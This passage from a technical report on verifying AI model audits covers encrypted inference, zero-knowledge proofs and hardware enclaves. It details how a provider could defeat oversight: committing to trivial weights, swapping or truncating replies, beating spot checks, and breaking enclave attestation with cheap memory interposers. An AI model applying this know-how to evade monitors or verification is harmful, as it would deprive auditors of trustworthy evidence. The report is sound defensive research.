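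The danger is greater in the reverse arrangement, where the provider encrypts its weights and the auditor runs the model. The provider then has to decrypt each result for the auditor, who already has the encrypted weights and can use the result to recover the key. Li and Micciancio give a similar example in which hospitals upload encrypted medical records, and an investigator who is supposed to see only statistics could expose the whole database. With a fixed test, the provider could decrypt just one total at the end and add a lot of noise to it, but an adaptive auditor needs every result to choose the next prompt.

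Li and Micciancio proved that for any number k, some approximate schemes are secure for k decryptions and completely insecure after one more. They mention changing the key every k computations, but here the provider would have to re-encrypt the whole model each time.

Researchers have debated how much this matters in practice. Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020), in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, responded to an early version of the attack by asking which applications it affects. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* says that the usual guarantee may be too weak "for some special practical applications". An adaptive audit with encrypted weights looks like one of them, because the encryption is meant to hide the weights from the auditor, who also receives the results.

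The repair is to add random noise to each decrypted result before anyone else sees it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, proved that this works and calculated that it takes about 75 bits of noise at a typical security level, or about 45 under a more relaxed definition of security. Each additional bit doubles the size of the noise. They also showed that an attack exists if the noise is substantially smaller. The noise has to cover the worst-case error, because fitting it to the actual error in each result isn't safe.

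The proof covers attackers who choose each query after seeing earlier results, but its bound on the attacker's advantage grows with the number of queries. To keep the same security, the noise must grow with the square root of that number. For the 2 million tokens the model writes in the reference campaign, this adds about ten bits to the noise.

Cachemir's settings scale its numbers by about 41 bits, so 45 bits of noise would drown out the results. To avoid this, the system would have to use larger numbers, which would slow down every step. Developers don't always add that much noise. *HE-OFT* adds noise only eight times as large as the error in a fresh encryption, a value it takes from a software library's tests. It estimates that, with ten parties sharing the key, an attacker could recover the key after about 500,000 repeated queries. The reference campaign would involve about four times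 as many decryptions, although few of them would repeat the same query.

### How fast is it in 2026?

In 2023, a system called PUMA ran a 7-billion-parameter model in about five minutes per token, with the work split across three computers. The table shows more recent results and two older MPC systems that researchers still use for comparison. The MPC figures come from Das and colleagues' review.

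| System | Method | Model | Hardware | Length of text | Time | Writes text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | FHE | Llama 3 8B | One H100 GPU | 128-token prompt | 366.4 seconds per prompt | No |
| TurboFHE | FHE | Llama 3 8B | One H100 GPU | 128 private tokens | 94.5 seconds per prompt | No |
| TurboFHE | FHE | Llama 3 8B | Eight H100 GPUs | 128 private tokens | 25.3 seconds per prompt | No |
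| Cachemir | FHE | Llama 3 8B | One A100 GPU | 64-token prompt, growing to 512 tokens | 1.61 minutes per token | Yes |
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer | 7 to 13 billion parameters | GPUs | Not compared | 23 to 38 seconds per pass, without preparation | One pass per token |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 7 billion parameters or more | Ordinary processors | Not compared | 832 seconds per token | Yes |

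*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically splits an encrypted computation among several GPUs. Its best time was 21.6 seconds, on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. TurboFHE and Themis only process a prompt, which is enough to predict the first token of the reply. They could generate more tokens by processing the whole text again for each one. On one H100, TurboFHE would then take about a minute and a half per token, roughly the same as Cachemir, if the conversation stayed within 128 tokens.

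Ma and colleagues' FuseFSS runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on GPT-style models and on BERT, an older kind of language model that classifies text and doesn't write it. If the improvement carried over to the larger models in the table, a pass would take about 15 to 31 seconds. Its keys are also 20 to 24% smaller, but SIGMA's keys take up 255 to 419 gigabytes for a single pass of those larger models, and the parties have to throw them away afterwards.

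Cachemir's speed is uncertain. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) retested it with their own version of the software and got 8.16 minutes per token on the same type of GPU, about five times the original figure. The two papers share several authors, and both estimate the total time from the times of the separate parts. Both report about 4.25 hours per token for Cachemir on ordinary processors, so they disagree about how much the GPU helps. ROSETTA moves some of the non-linear steps to a second encryption scheme, which makes it 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir in the same tests. It would still need about 4 to 5.5 minutes per token.

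Comparisons between systems are generally risky. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of the systems they reviewed and found only one pair with directly comparable published results. The others differed in their security assumptions, the accuracy of the model, what they counted in the running time, or something else. The figures are good enough to show whether a reply takes seconds or hours, but not to rank the systems.

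These systems are all too slow for an auditor who wants to read each reply before writing the next prompt. At DEF CON, participants sent a prompt about every 80 seconds. A short reply of 50 tokens would take 80 minutes with Cachemir by its own figures, or nearly seven hours by ROSETTA's measurement. BumbleBee would need more than 11 hours. SIGMA would take at least 19 minutes and use up more than 12 terabytes of keys. A level 2 program can wait, but it would complete only four or five conversations a day on one of Cachemir's GPUs, even if processing the auditor's prompts took no time.

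### Why the largest models remain out of reach

The largest model that researchers have protected with conventional cryptography grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, according to Das and colleagues. It has stayed there since, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. Larger private systems exist, but with compromises. One protects a 70-billion-parameter model with only partial encryption. Another protects a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses only about 2.8 billion parameters for each token. Like many of the largest models, it divides its parameters among "experts", so a secure system also has to hide which experts a prompt uses.

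Das and colleagues estimated how long existing methods would take to generate a token on larger models. An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds. At that size, SIGMA would take about 115 seconds, PUMA 27 minutes and BumbleBee 2.3 hours. At 405 billion parameters, the estimates are 384 seconds, 2.6 hours and 13 hours, respectively.

Faster processors would not remove the delay from sending data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, SIGMA's keys would come to about 1.4 terabytes per pass, and sending them over a fast local network would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the computation. The MPC methods would also exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token while they run, which would take 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit internet connection. FHE needs far less communication but much more computing.

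Processing many prompts together lowers the average time per token, but this is of limited help to an adaptive auditor. An FHE system called NEXUS averages 52 seconds per token when it handles 32 prompts at once on four GPUs, and takes about 28 minutes when it handles one. The full batch takes 32 times 52 seconds, which is also about 28 minutes, so each conversation waits just as long for its next token. A program could use the batch to run 32 conversations in parallel, but a person following up on one suspicious reply would gain nothing.

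Some researchers have tried to save time by scrambling the model's internal numbers without properly encrypting them. Das and colleagues report that attackers have since recovered weights from one such scheme and reconstructed users' inputs from another.

An auditor also can't add this protection to an existing API on its own. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware methods that protect them from the provider without the provider's help. For FHE, the provider would have to replace the model's non-linear steps with polynomials, check that the modified model still behaves the same, and run it on separate machines.

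Researchers have made these systems much faster. On the same H100, Themis takes less than a quarter as long as an earlier method adapted for the comparison, and TurboFHE is nearly four times as fast as Themis. But Cachemir would have to become about 80 times faster to return a 50-token reply within a minute from a model with 8 billion parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters is 125 times larger.

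## What can zero-knowledge proofs add?

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the long delays of secure computation, because the provider runs its model unencrypted and proves afterwards that the model produced the replies. But the auditor usually has to reveal its prompts to the provider.

### Commit first, ask later

Once the provider has published a commitment to its weights, it sends a proof with each reply. *Hollow-LLM Attack* gives the exact condition for accepting that proof. Let A be the model's architecture, which these systems usually treat as public, x the prompt, y the reply and Com(W) the commitment to the weights W. The auditor's software runs

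Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π),

where π is the proof. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), it accepts exactly when there are weights that match the commitment and make A produce y from x.

The auditor can choose x long after the provider has published the commitment, so it can read each reply before writing the next prompt and include earlier turns in x. The chance that any false proof passes grows only in proportion to the number of proofs. For *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's layers one by one, that chance is about 3 in 10<sup>37</sup> per proof, or about 3 in 10<sup>33</sup> over 10,000 proofs.

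A provider's commitment to its weights is more useful when the prompts are adaptive. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider can train a model to pass an audit it knows in advance. A provider that has committed to its weights can't retrain them during the session, and it can't have trained them on prompts the auditor had not yet written. With a fixed test, the auditor has to be sure nobody leaked the prompts before the provider committed.

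However, such a proof shows only that some committed weights produced the reply. Those weights could be poor, or different from the ones the provider sells. A provider could commit to trivial weights that need hardly any computing, and its proofs would still pass. *Hollow-LLM Attack* takes its title from this weakness. A red-teamer would soon notice a useless model, but an unusually cautious one would be harder to spot.

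A provider that reads the prompts could also add an instruction to refuse the dangerous ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by requiring the provider to show the whole text the model received, including any system prompt, and having the auditor reject any proof for a text whose beginning is hidden. Some providers want to keep their system prompts secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, has the provider commit to the system prompt along with the weights, which keeps the prompt secret but prevents it from changing between questions. Neither proof covers a separate filter that blocks a reply after the model has written it.

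### The provider still reads the prompts

*NanoZK* hides the weights and the model's internal activity from the auditor, and it can hide the prompt from a third party who checks the proof later. But the provider sees the prompt in plain text, so the auditor's secrets are as exposed as they would be with an ordinary API. The provider can also stop answering if it dislikes the findings. Solberg notes that a server can always decline a request, so the auditor should at least count refusals.

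In principle, the two sides could hide the prompts by combining these proofs with FHE or MPC, but the proofs would add to the delays of the encrypted computation.

### How to check a calculation without repeating it

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while language models normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each step. Because of this rounding, the result depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and that order can change with the GPU's software or the number of requests it handles at once. A tiny difference can change one token and then every token after it. Solberg therefore converts the model to use only whole numbers, with weights between −127 and 127 and a fixed rounding rule for every step. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, also proves a whole-number version of its model.

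The converted model differs slightly from the original. Solberg tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and found that the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in ordinary text. The converted model scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original, and did almost as well on school mathematics. Neither benchmark measures refusals or other safety behaviour. Song objects to the whole approach because providers don't serve converted models, and proposes checking the ordinary floating-point computation within error margins instead.

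Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which comes down to adding up many products. The sumcheck protocol lets the auditor check a huge sum without adding up its terms. Take the formula g(a, b) = 2 + 3a + b + 4ab, and suppose the provider claims that its four values, with a and b each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 20. The check then goes as follows:

1. The provider adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 10a. The auditor checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 5 and 15, add up to 20.
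2. The auditor picks a random number for a, say 6, which makes 5 + 10a equal to 65. The provider sends g(6, b) = 20 + 25b, and the auditor checks that 20 and 45 add up to 65.
3. The auditor picks a random number for b, say 3, which makes 20 + 25b equal to 95. It then works out g(6, 3) from the original formula and also gets 95, so it accepts the claim.

This saves nothing with four terms, but a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. A provider that starts from a false total has to send a wrong formula at some point. A wrong formula agrees with the right one at very few numbers, and in Sable the auditor's random numbers come from about 2<sup>124</sup> possibilities. The last step needs one value that depends on the secret weights. The provider reveals this value and uses the commitment to prove it correct. A zero-knowledge system masks such values because each reveals a little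 about the weights.

Exponentials and other non-linear steps don't reduce to sums and products so easily. For these, both sides use a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and the provider proves that every entry it used is in the table. Suppose a table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the provider used 4 twice and 9 once. Then

1/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 9) = 2/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 9)

for every z, with one fraction per use on the left and one per table entry on the right. If the provider had used a 5, the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random z. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens covers about 108 billion lookups.

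The auditor doesn't have to be present to pick the random numbers, because the provider can compute them from a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of everything in the proof so far. The provider has no practical way to steer the numbers, and the proof becomes a file that the auditor can check at any time.

### How fast are the proofs?

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove a calculation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve mainly as a way for users to detect a substituted model, but outside evaluators also need to detect substitution.

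On one H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, counting both prompt and output tokens. This takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. A proof is about 19 megabytes, and an auditor can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

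The speed of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24 requests. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that a single request runs at only about 17 tokens per second. At that speed, a full-length request takes about a minute, which is still fast enough for an auditor who picks each prompt. The auditor can read the reply at once and have the proof checked by the time the next prompt is ready, even at the DEF CON pace.

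A FlashProve request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, which is just enough for the reference campaign but too little for the long replies that Jamil and Schmitt allowed. By default, each proof covers only one token, which must be the model's top choice after the given text, so a 200-token reply would need 200 proofs. According to Solberg, an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

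FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that makes a chatbot's replies vary. If the model always picks the most likely token, an auditor who repeats a prompt gets the same reply and would miss failures that appear only after several tries, like those CAISI found. A provider can also cut a reply short, for example just before the dangerous part, because the proof then passes as a proof of a shorter reply.

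Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stops. The auditor contributes a random number that determines the sampling, so the provider cannot generate several replies and send the most harmless one. On one workstation GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B and 398 seconds to prove 16,384. The proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as inference. After a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, the model would take about three seconds to generate a 50-token reply.

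Even so, Sable's version of the model can't output a token that is less than about one eight-thousandth as likely as the most likely one, so some very rare failures may never appear. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg intends the present system for models with public weights.

An auditor would also have to trust the proof software. Anthropic proved the main security properties of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The team released two programs for checking proofs, a fast one and a slow one written in Lean, and they agreed on every test proof. An auditor could use the fast program for routine replies and recheck important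 replies with the slow one.

Zero-knowledge proofs will probably become practical for longer texts and larger models. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports a talk in which Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers have narrowed the gap between proving and inference over the past two years. Attestable has announced proofs for texts of up to 16,000 tokens with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. But the announcement doesn't name the proof system or include a security analysis, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, so auditors have little reason to rely on it yet.

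### How many proofs can one commitment support?

Each Sable proof gives away a little of the model. Sable encodes a column of weights as a list twice as long, in such a way that any half of the list determines the whole column. Each proof reveals the list at 153 random places out of about 4.2 million. After T proofs, the auditor can expect to hold a share of

1 − e<sup>−153T/4,194,304</sup>

of the list. The share reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs, and simple algebra then gives the auditor every weight. A smaller number isn't safe either, since the auditor already has part of the information.

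With one proof per conversation, the reference campaign would give the auditor 31% of the list. But an adaptive auditor may want a proof for every reply. If each conversation has four replies, that takes 40,000 proofs, and the auditor could compute the weights before the campaign was half finished. A fixed test can use fewer proofs, because the provider can cover several conversations of equal length with one.

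FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests if every batch contains 24. With the setting that checks whole replies, 40,000 replies would use fewer than 1,700 full batches. An auditor who wants each proof before sending the next request would use 40,000 single-request batches, or only 6% of the limit.

With the default setting, the reference campaign could exceed the batch limit. The model writes 2 million tokens in the campaign, and proving them one at a time would take 2 million batches, nearly three times the limit. If the auditor let the provider collect the requests and prove them later in full batches, about 83,000 batches would be enough. Proofs that other auditors and customers want from the same model would count toward the same limit.

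Once it runs out, the provider has to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes. The commitments reveal nothing about the weights, so the auditor can't tell by comparing them whether both are to the same model. The provider would also have to prove that they are, or it could switch models in the middle of a campaign.

Song describes a commitment that can be reused without limit. The fastest version so far takes 450 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song says the argument that it is zero-knowledge is partly unfinished.

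### Can the auditor check only some of the replies?

Spot checks would save most of the computing. The provider sends all its replies, and the auditor then picks k of them at random and demands proofs. If a share p of the replies is false, the auditor finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

With p = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. In general, the auditor needs about 3/p proofs to reach 95%. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs would take under an hour on one H100, while 10,000 would take more than a day.

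Random checks work well against a provider that saves money by sending many requests to a cheaper model. But a provider that wants to pass a red-team exercise may need to falsify only one reply. If one reply in 10,000 is false, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it, and the auditor would need 9,500 checks to reach 95%. The provider sees every prompt, so it knows which reply would embarrass it most and can replace it with a refusal from a safer model.

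A false reply can also do more damage in an adaptive search than in a fixed test. In the medication example, a false safe answer might lead the auditor to abandon the most promising wording and never write the prompts that would have followed. So the auditor should ask for a proof whenever a reply determines where the search goes next, and can check the other replies at random.

The auditor also has to check whole replies. A provider that changes a reply's first word from "Sure" to "Sorry" may not need to change anything else, because the committed model will probably continue with a refusal, leaving only one token in 200 false. If the provider made one such change in 1% of the reference campaign's conversations, 100 of the 2 million tokens would be false. An auditor who checked 300 random tokens with FlashProve's default setting would have only a 1.5% chance of catching the provider.

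Song's system spot-checks parts of each reply and has the same weakness. At the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples per proof from 315 to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much work, and a provider could still change the first word. Song designed the system to catch providers that cut costs, and explicitly excludes detecting small changes to the output from its goals.

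Spot checks also fail if the provider can excuse a missing proof. Sable's whole-number model has no defined result when an intermediate value becomes too large, so even an honest provider cannot complete the proof. The auditor can confirm this fault by running the model if the weights are public, but a dishonest provider with secret weights could claim it whenever the auditor picked a false reply. The auditor could count every missing proof as a false reply, but then an honest provider might fail the audit because of an unusual prompt. Song adds that these faults depend on the model's hidden activity, so an auditor could learn something about the model by seeing which prompts cause them.

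### What about new measuring code?

FlashProve and Sable prove that a model produced certain text. A level 4 auditor, who writes measuring code during the session, needs proofs of other statements. For example, the provider might have to prove that a new lie detector gave a score of 0.7 when applied to the activations at layer 40. The extra computing can be tiny. Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, so a detector that takes a weighted sum of them needs 5,120 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 32 billion for the model itself.

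Preparing the new statement may take longer than proving it. The 2016 proof system Groth16 needs a separate setup for each calculation. The setup's participants generate secret random numbers and then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. An auditor who revised a detector ten times in an afternoon would need ten setups, each with participants it trusted. A universal system needs only one setup for all calculations up to a certain size. FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hashes and need no secret setup.

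Researchers have largely moved away from proof systems that need a new secret setup for every calculation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes the shift from one such system, Groth16, to Halo2, which does not need a new setup each time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) divides a model into layers and then into small pieces of fixed size, proves each piece and merges the proofs. This method is meant to support models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. An auditor's new code could perhaps reuse such pieces, but someone would still have to rewrite the code in whole-number arithmetic and check that the statement being proved means what the auditor intended. The provider would also have to read the code to run it, and decide whether its output revealed too much.

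The earlier audit prototypes mostly avoided these problems by fixing in advance what would be proved. South and colleagues' system certifies that a model with secret weights achieved a stated accuracy or fairness score on a public set of inputs, which makes it a fixed test. ZkAudit, also from 2024, comes closer to what a level 4 auditor needs. The provider commits to its training data and weights, proves that it trained the model on that data, and can then answer questions about either, such as whether the data include a copyrighted work. The auditor could base each question on the last answer, but the provider would have to prepare a new proof every time. The ZkAudit paper also demonstrates the system only on image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

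## Can a hardware enclave host an open-ended session?

An enclave can hide the prompts from the provider, which zero-knowledge proofs normally can't, and it runs the model at close to normal speed. This is enough for a level 3 session, in which the auditor reads each reply before writing the next prompt. Level 4 is harder because both sides approve the enclave's software before the session starts, but a level 4 auditor writes new software during it. Both sides also have to trust the hardware, and researchers have recently found cheap ways for a machine's owner to break the enclave's protection.

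### How the two sides come to trust an enclave

Before anyone sends a secret to an enclave, they need evidence that the chip is genuine and runs the software they expect. The chain of trust that Trask and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. The processor derives its private signing key from the secret numbers built into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
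2. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key for encrypting its memory. No software can read this key, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops.
3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the model. Each layer computes a hash of the next before starting it. Together these hashes form the measurement, which changes if anyone alters any layer.
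4. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The nonce shows that the report is new, and the public key lets the auditor encrypt messages that only this enclave can read.
5. The auditor compares the measurement with the one it expects. To know what to expect, it builds the software from public source code or relies on someone who has. The build has to be reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file.
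6. If everything matches, the auditor sends its prompts. The provider makes the same checks before it releases its weights.

The GPU, which runs most of the model's computation, needs its own check. An NVIDIA GPU signs a similar report with its own key, and NVIDIA publishes the expected measurements. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) found that checking the processor and the GPU together took about 1.2 seconds, although the test system had to skip some of the verification.

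Both sides still have to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers of this chain, such as the processor's microcode, because those layers are closed source. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) says that attestation cannot reveal a flaw or backdoor in the software it identifies, and that there is no scalable way to verify that a chip matches its published design.

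The measurement can also be incomplete. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized this problem. If the measurement omits a setting, the operator can change the setting without anyone noticing. In a red-team exercise, that setting might turn on an extra safety filter. The weights are data, so the program has to hash them separately. If it hashes them too early during loading or leaves out some of their properties, it could give two quite different models the same hash.

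### Fixed software and new questions

The measurement identifies the enclave's code, but nobody knows in advance what the prompts will be at levels 2 and 3, or what all of the code will be at level 4. New prompts are the easier problem because they are data, so a chat program has the same measurement whatever the auditor types into it.

Letting the auditor log in to the enclave and work there as on any other computer would allow new code, but the auditor could also copy the weights. Trask and colleagues point out that someone who can log in can also change the software after the chip has signed its report. Login access can be left open by accident, too. Schambach and colleagues note that administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can open a command line inside a protected machine unless its designers prevent it.

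The two sides could instead stop the enclave, approve new software and start again. Restarting can be quick. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, cut the time to load an open model with 120 billion parameters into a GPU enclave from 287 seconds to 8.4. Approval takes much longer, because someone at the provider has to read the code. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review, not computing, the main bottleneck in their work. Several designs try to avoid a new review for every change.

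The enclave can run a fixed chat program. The auditor encrypts each prompt on its own machine, and the program decrypts it, runs the model, keeps the conversation in protected memory and returns an encrypted reply. Companies already sell "private inference" services that work this way. This design reaches level 3. It also covers level 2, because the auditor can run a search program on its own machine and send the resulting prompts through the same channel. The provider doesn't have to approve or know about the search program.

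In return, the provider has to accept that it can't read the auditor's prompts or the model's replies. It can build limits into the chat program, such as a maximum number of messages. If the provider launched the enclave, it can also switch the enclave off at any time, though without knowing what the auditor has found.

A fixed program can support some new measurements. A simple lie detector is a weighted sum of activations, and its coefficients are data, so the auditor could send new ones during the session and get a new detector without new code. Both sides would only have to approve the general formula. More unusual measurements would still need level 4.

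An approved search program can run inside the enclave and release only agreed results, such as the number of failures of each kind. This design exposes less of the model than a chat channel does, but it reaches only level 2 and lets the provider read the auditor's method. The provider could then run the search itself and might find the same prompts. The auditor should therefore send its starting questions and random numbers separately, as encrypted data.

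**Unseen code under fixed rules.** *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) fixes what the code may do without specifying the code itself. The parties first agree on a "Commitment Manifest", which lists the participants, the programs and data each will bring, how the programs may connect, and who may collect each output. A control program in the enclave locks the manifest and rejects any later replacement. It also signs the manifest with a key that the hardware report covers, so each side can check the rules before sending anything.

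The auditor's code arrives as WebAssembly, which cannot reach files, the network or another program's memory unless the system running it grants access. The control program quarantines each submission and discards it if it requests access the manifest doesn't allow, so the provider never has to read the code.

In the published prototype, the run starts once everyone has submitted everything, and nobody can add code afterwards. That amounts to level 2 with a secret search program. To reach level 4, the auditor could submit a small interpreter, which executes instructions it receives as data, and the manifest could let the auditor send it new instructions during the run. Thijsman and colleagues haven't built this. Their prototype also ran on ordinary processors without a GPU, and it neither encrypts its network traffic nor verifies who submits code.

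A more basic problem is that the manifest controls which outputs exist but not what they contain. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious program could hide secrets in a permitted output. For example, a detector that should return a 32-bit score could return 32 bits of the weights. The provider can limit the damage by capping the size of the output. At one score per conversation, the reference campaign would release 40 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of any large model. But code could also leak information by varying how long it takes to run, and Thijsman and colleagues leave defences against this to future work.

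**Hidden code made of harmless operations.** Trask and colleagues use a tool called syft-restrict, which lets either side black out parts of the code it submits. The tool checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these can send data out of the enclave. The other side reads the rest and decides whether to approve it. The idea is that every program consists of steps too basic to be secret. This also protects the auditor, since hidden inference code can't send the auditor's prompts out of the enclave. In their trial with Gemini, however, removing all of Google's proprietary operations would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluator accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

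The enclave runs new code whenever both sides have approved it, so this design can reach level 4, but only as fast as the provider's reviewers work. The provider could agree in advance to accept anything that passes the check, but this would be risky because harmless operations can add up to a harmful program. For example, multiplying the weights by one is an ordinary operation that produces a copy of the weights. The visible part of the code would therefore have to limit how much of any result the auditor receives.

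| Design | Highest level | Who reads the auditor's code | What the provider must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chat program | 3, plus simple new detectors | Nobody, since it stays on the auditor's machine | Prompts and replies that it cannot monitor |
| Approved search program | 2 | The provider | Prompts that it has not seen |
| 2cVM | 2 as built, 4 with an interpreter | Nobody | Unread code running near its model, with outputs that could hide secrets |
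| syft-restrict | 4, if the provider approves code during the session | The provider, except for the hidden parts | Frequent reviews, or automatic approval within strict output limits |

### Why GPU enclaves are fast

Homomorphic encryption slows every multiplication, but a GPU enclave runs multiplications at normal speed because the GPU works on unencrypted data. NVIDIA's GPUs protect their memory by blocking outside access, not by encrypting each byte. Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 GPU ran at 99.8% of their usual speed.

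Encryption slows the movement of data between the GPU and the processor. On the same GPU, the transfer speed fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and each transfer had a fixed delay of roughly 330 microseconds. Software for running language models makes many small transfers and normally overlaps them, but in confidential mode the transfers run one at a time. Yin and Wang's systems therefore produced 13 to 27% less text per second. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of their tests.

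*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of only 1 to 3% with well-configured software, compared with 30 to 40% with standard versions. Much of the difference came from how the processor sends work to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it travels through an encrypted channel. In a simulation of text generation, sending 181 separate commands per step made the system 2.4 times slower, while combining them into one made it only 4% slower. Both pairs of authors work for confidential-computing companies, but they explain the losses in similar ways.

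The slowdown is worst when the GPU handles one conversation at a time, as it would for an auditor working alone. With an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 GPU, Schambach and colleagues measured up to 74% more time between tokens, falling to about 35% with larger batches. A two-second reply would take about three and a half seconds at worst, compared with more than an hour under homomorphic encryption.

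Measuring a model's internal activity wouldn't add much time. At two bytes per activation, one layer of Qwen2.5-32B produces about 105 gigabytes over the whole reference campaign, which would take about ten seconds to copy from the GPU in large blocks. Copying the activations separately for each of the 2 million tokens the model writes would add about 11 minutes. But a level 4 auditor couldn't use some of NVIDIA's own profiling tools, which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode because they could leak protected data.

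Large models need several GPUs. Eight B300s have over 2 terabytes of memory in total, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each. Yin and Wang ran protected sessions across several of these GPUs, but found that attestation doesn't yet cover the software that manages the connections between them. The auditor has to trust the machine's operator for that software. Neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid measured models spread over several machines.

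### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a device placed between a processor and its memory. The first, Battering RAM, uses a $50 device. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device behaves normally during startup and passes all the checks, then lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory. Battering RAM and a second attack, WireTap, worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory.

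The third attack works on current DDR5 machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such attacks at around $170,000. They extracted the key used to authenticate a processor's reports from a fully updated Intel machine. With this key, an attacker can sign a valid report for software that isn't running in an enclave at all. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA report as their own. A provider could therefore read every prompt in an audit while the auditor received a valid attestation. The weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't fix it.

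Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that whoever controls the host machine's software can reconstruct users' prompts, without any extra device, by observing how a protected Intel processor uses its memory. The leak occurs while the processor converts text into tokens, before the GPU receives anything, so protecting the GPU doesn't help. They also wrote a converter whose memory use doesn't depend on the text, and they report that it adds little overhead compared with running the model. An audit program could include such a converter, or the auditor could convert its prompts on its own machine if the provider shared the list of tokens.

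The chip makers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because its technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states the same position, and Hornetz and colleagues note that Intel also excludes the kind of leak they exploited.

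This position is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, where the operator guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its customers. Thijsman and colleagues point out that the physical attacks require the machine's owner to be malicious, and that hacking into the machine isn't enough. But if the provider owns the machine, the enclave has to keep the auditor's secrets from a party that can open the case. All of these attacks then threaten the auditor's prompts, and TEE.fail also undermines the evidence about which model ran. They don't put the weights at further risk, because the provider already has them and the auditor only connects over the network. If the auditor owned the machine, the weights would be exposed instead, which few providers would accept.

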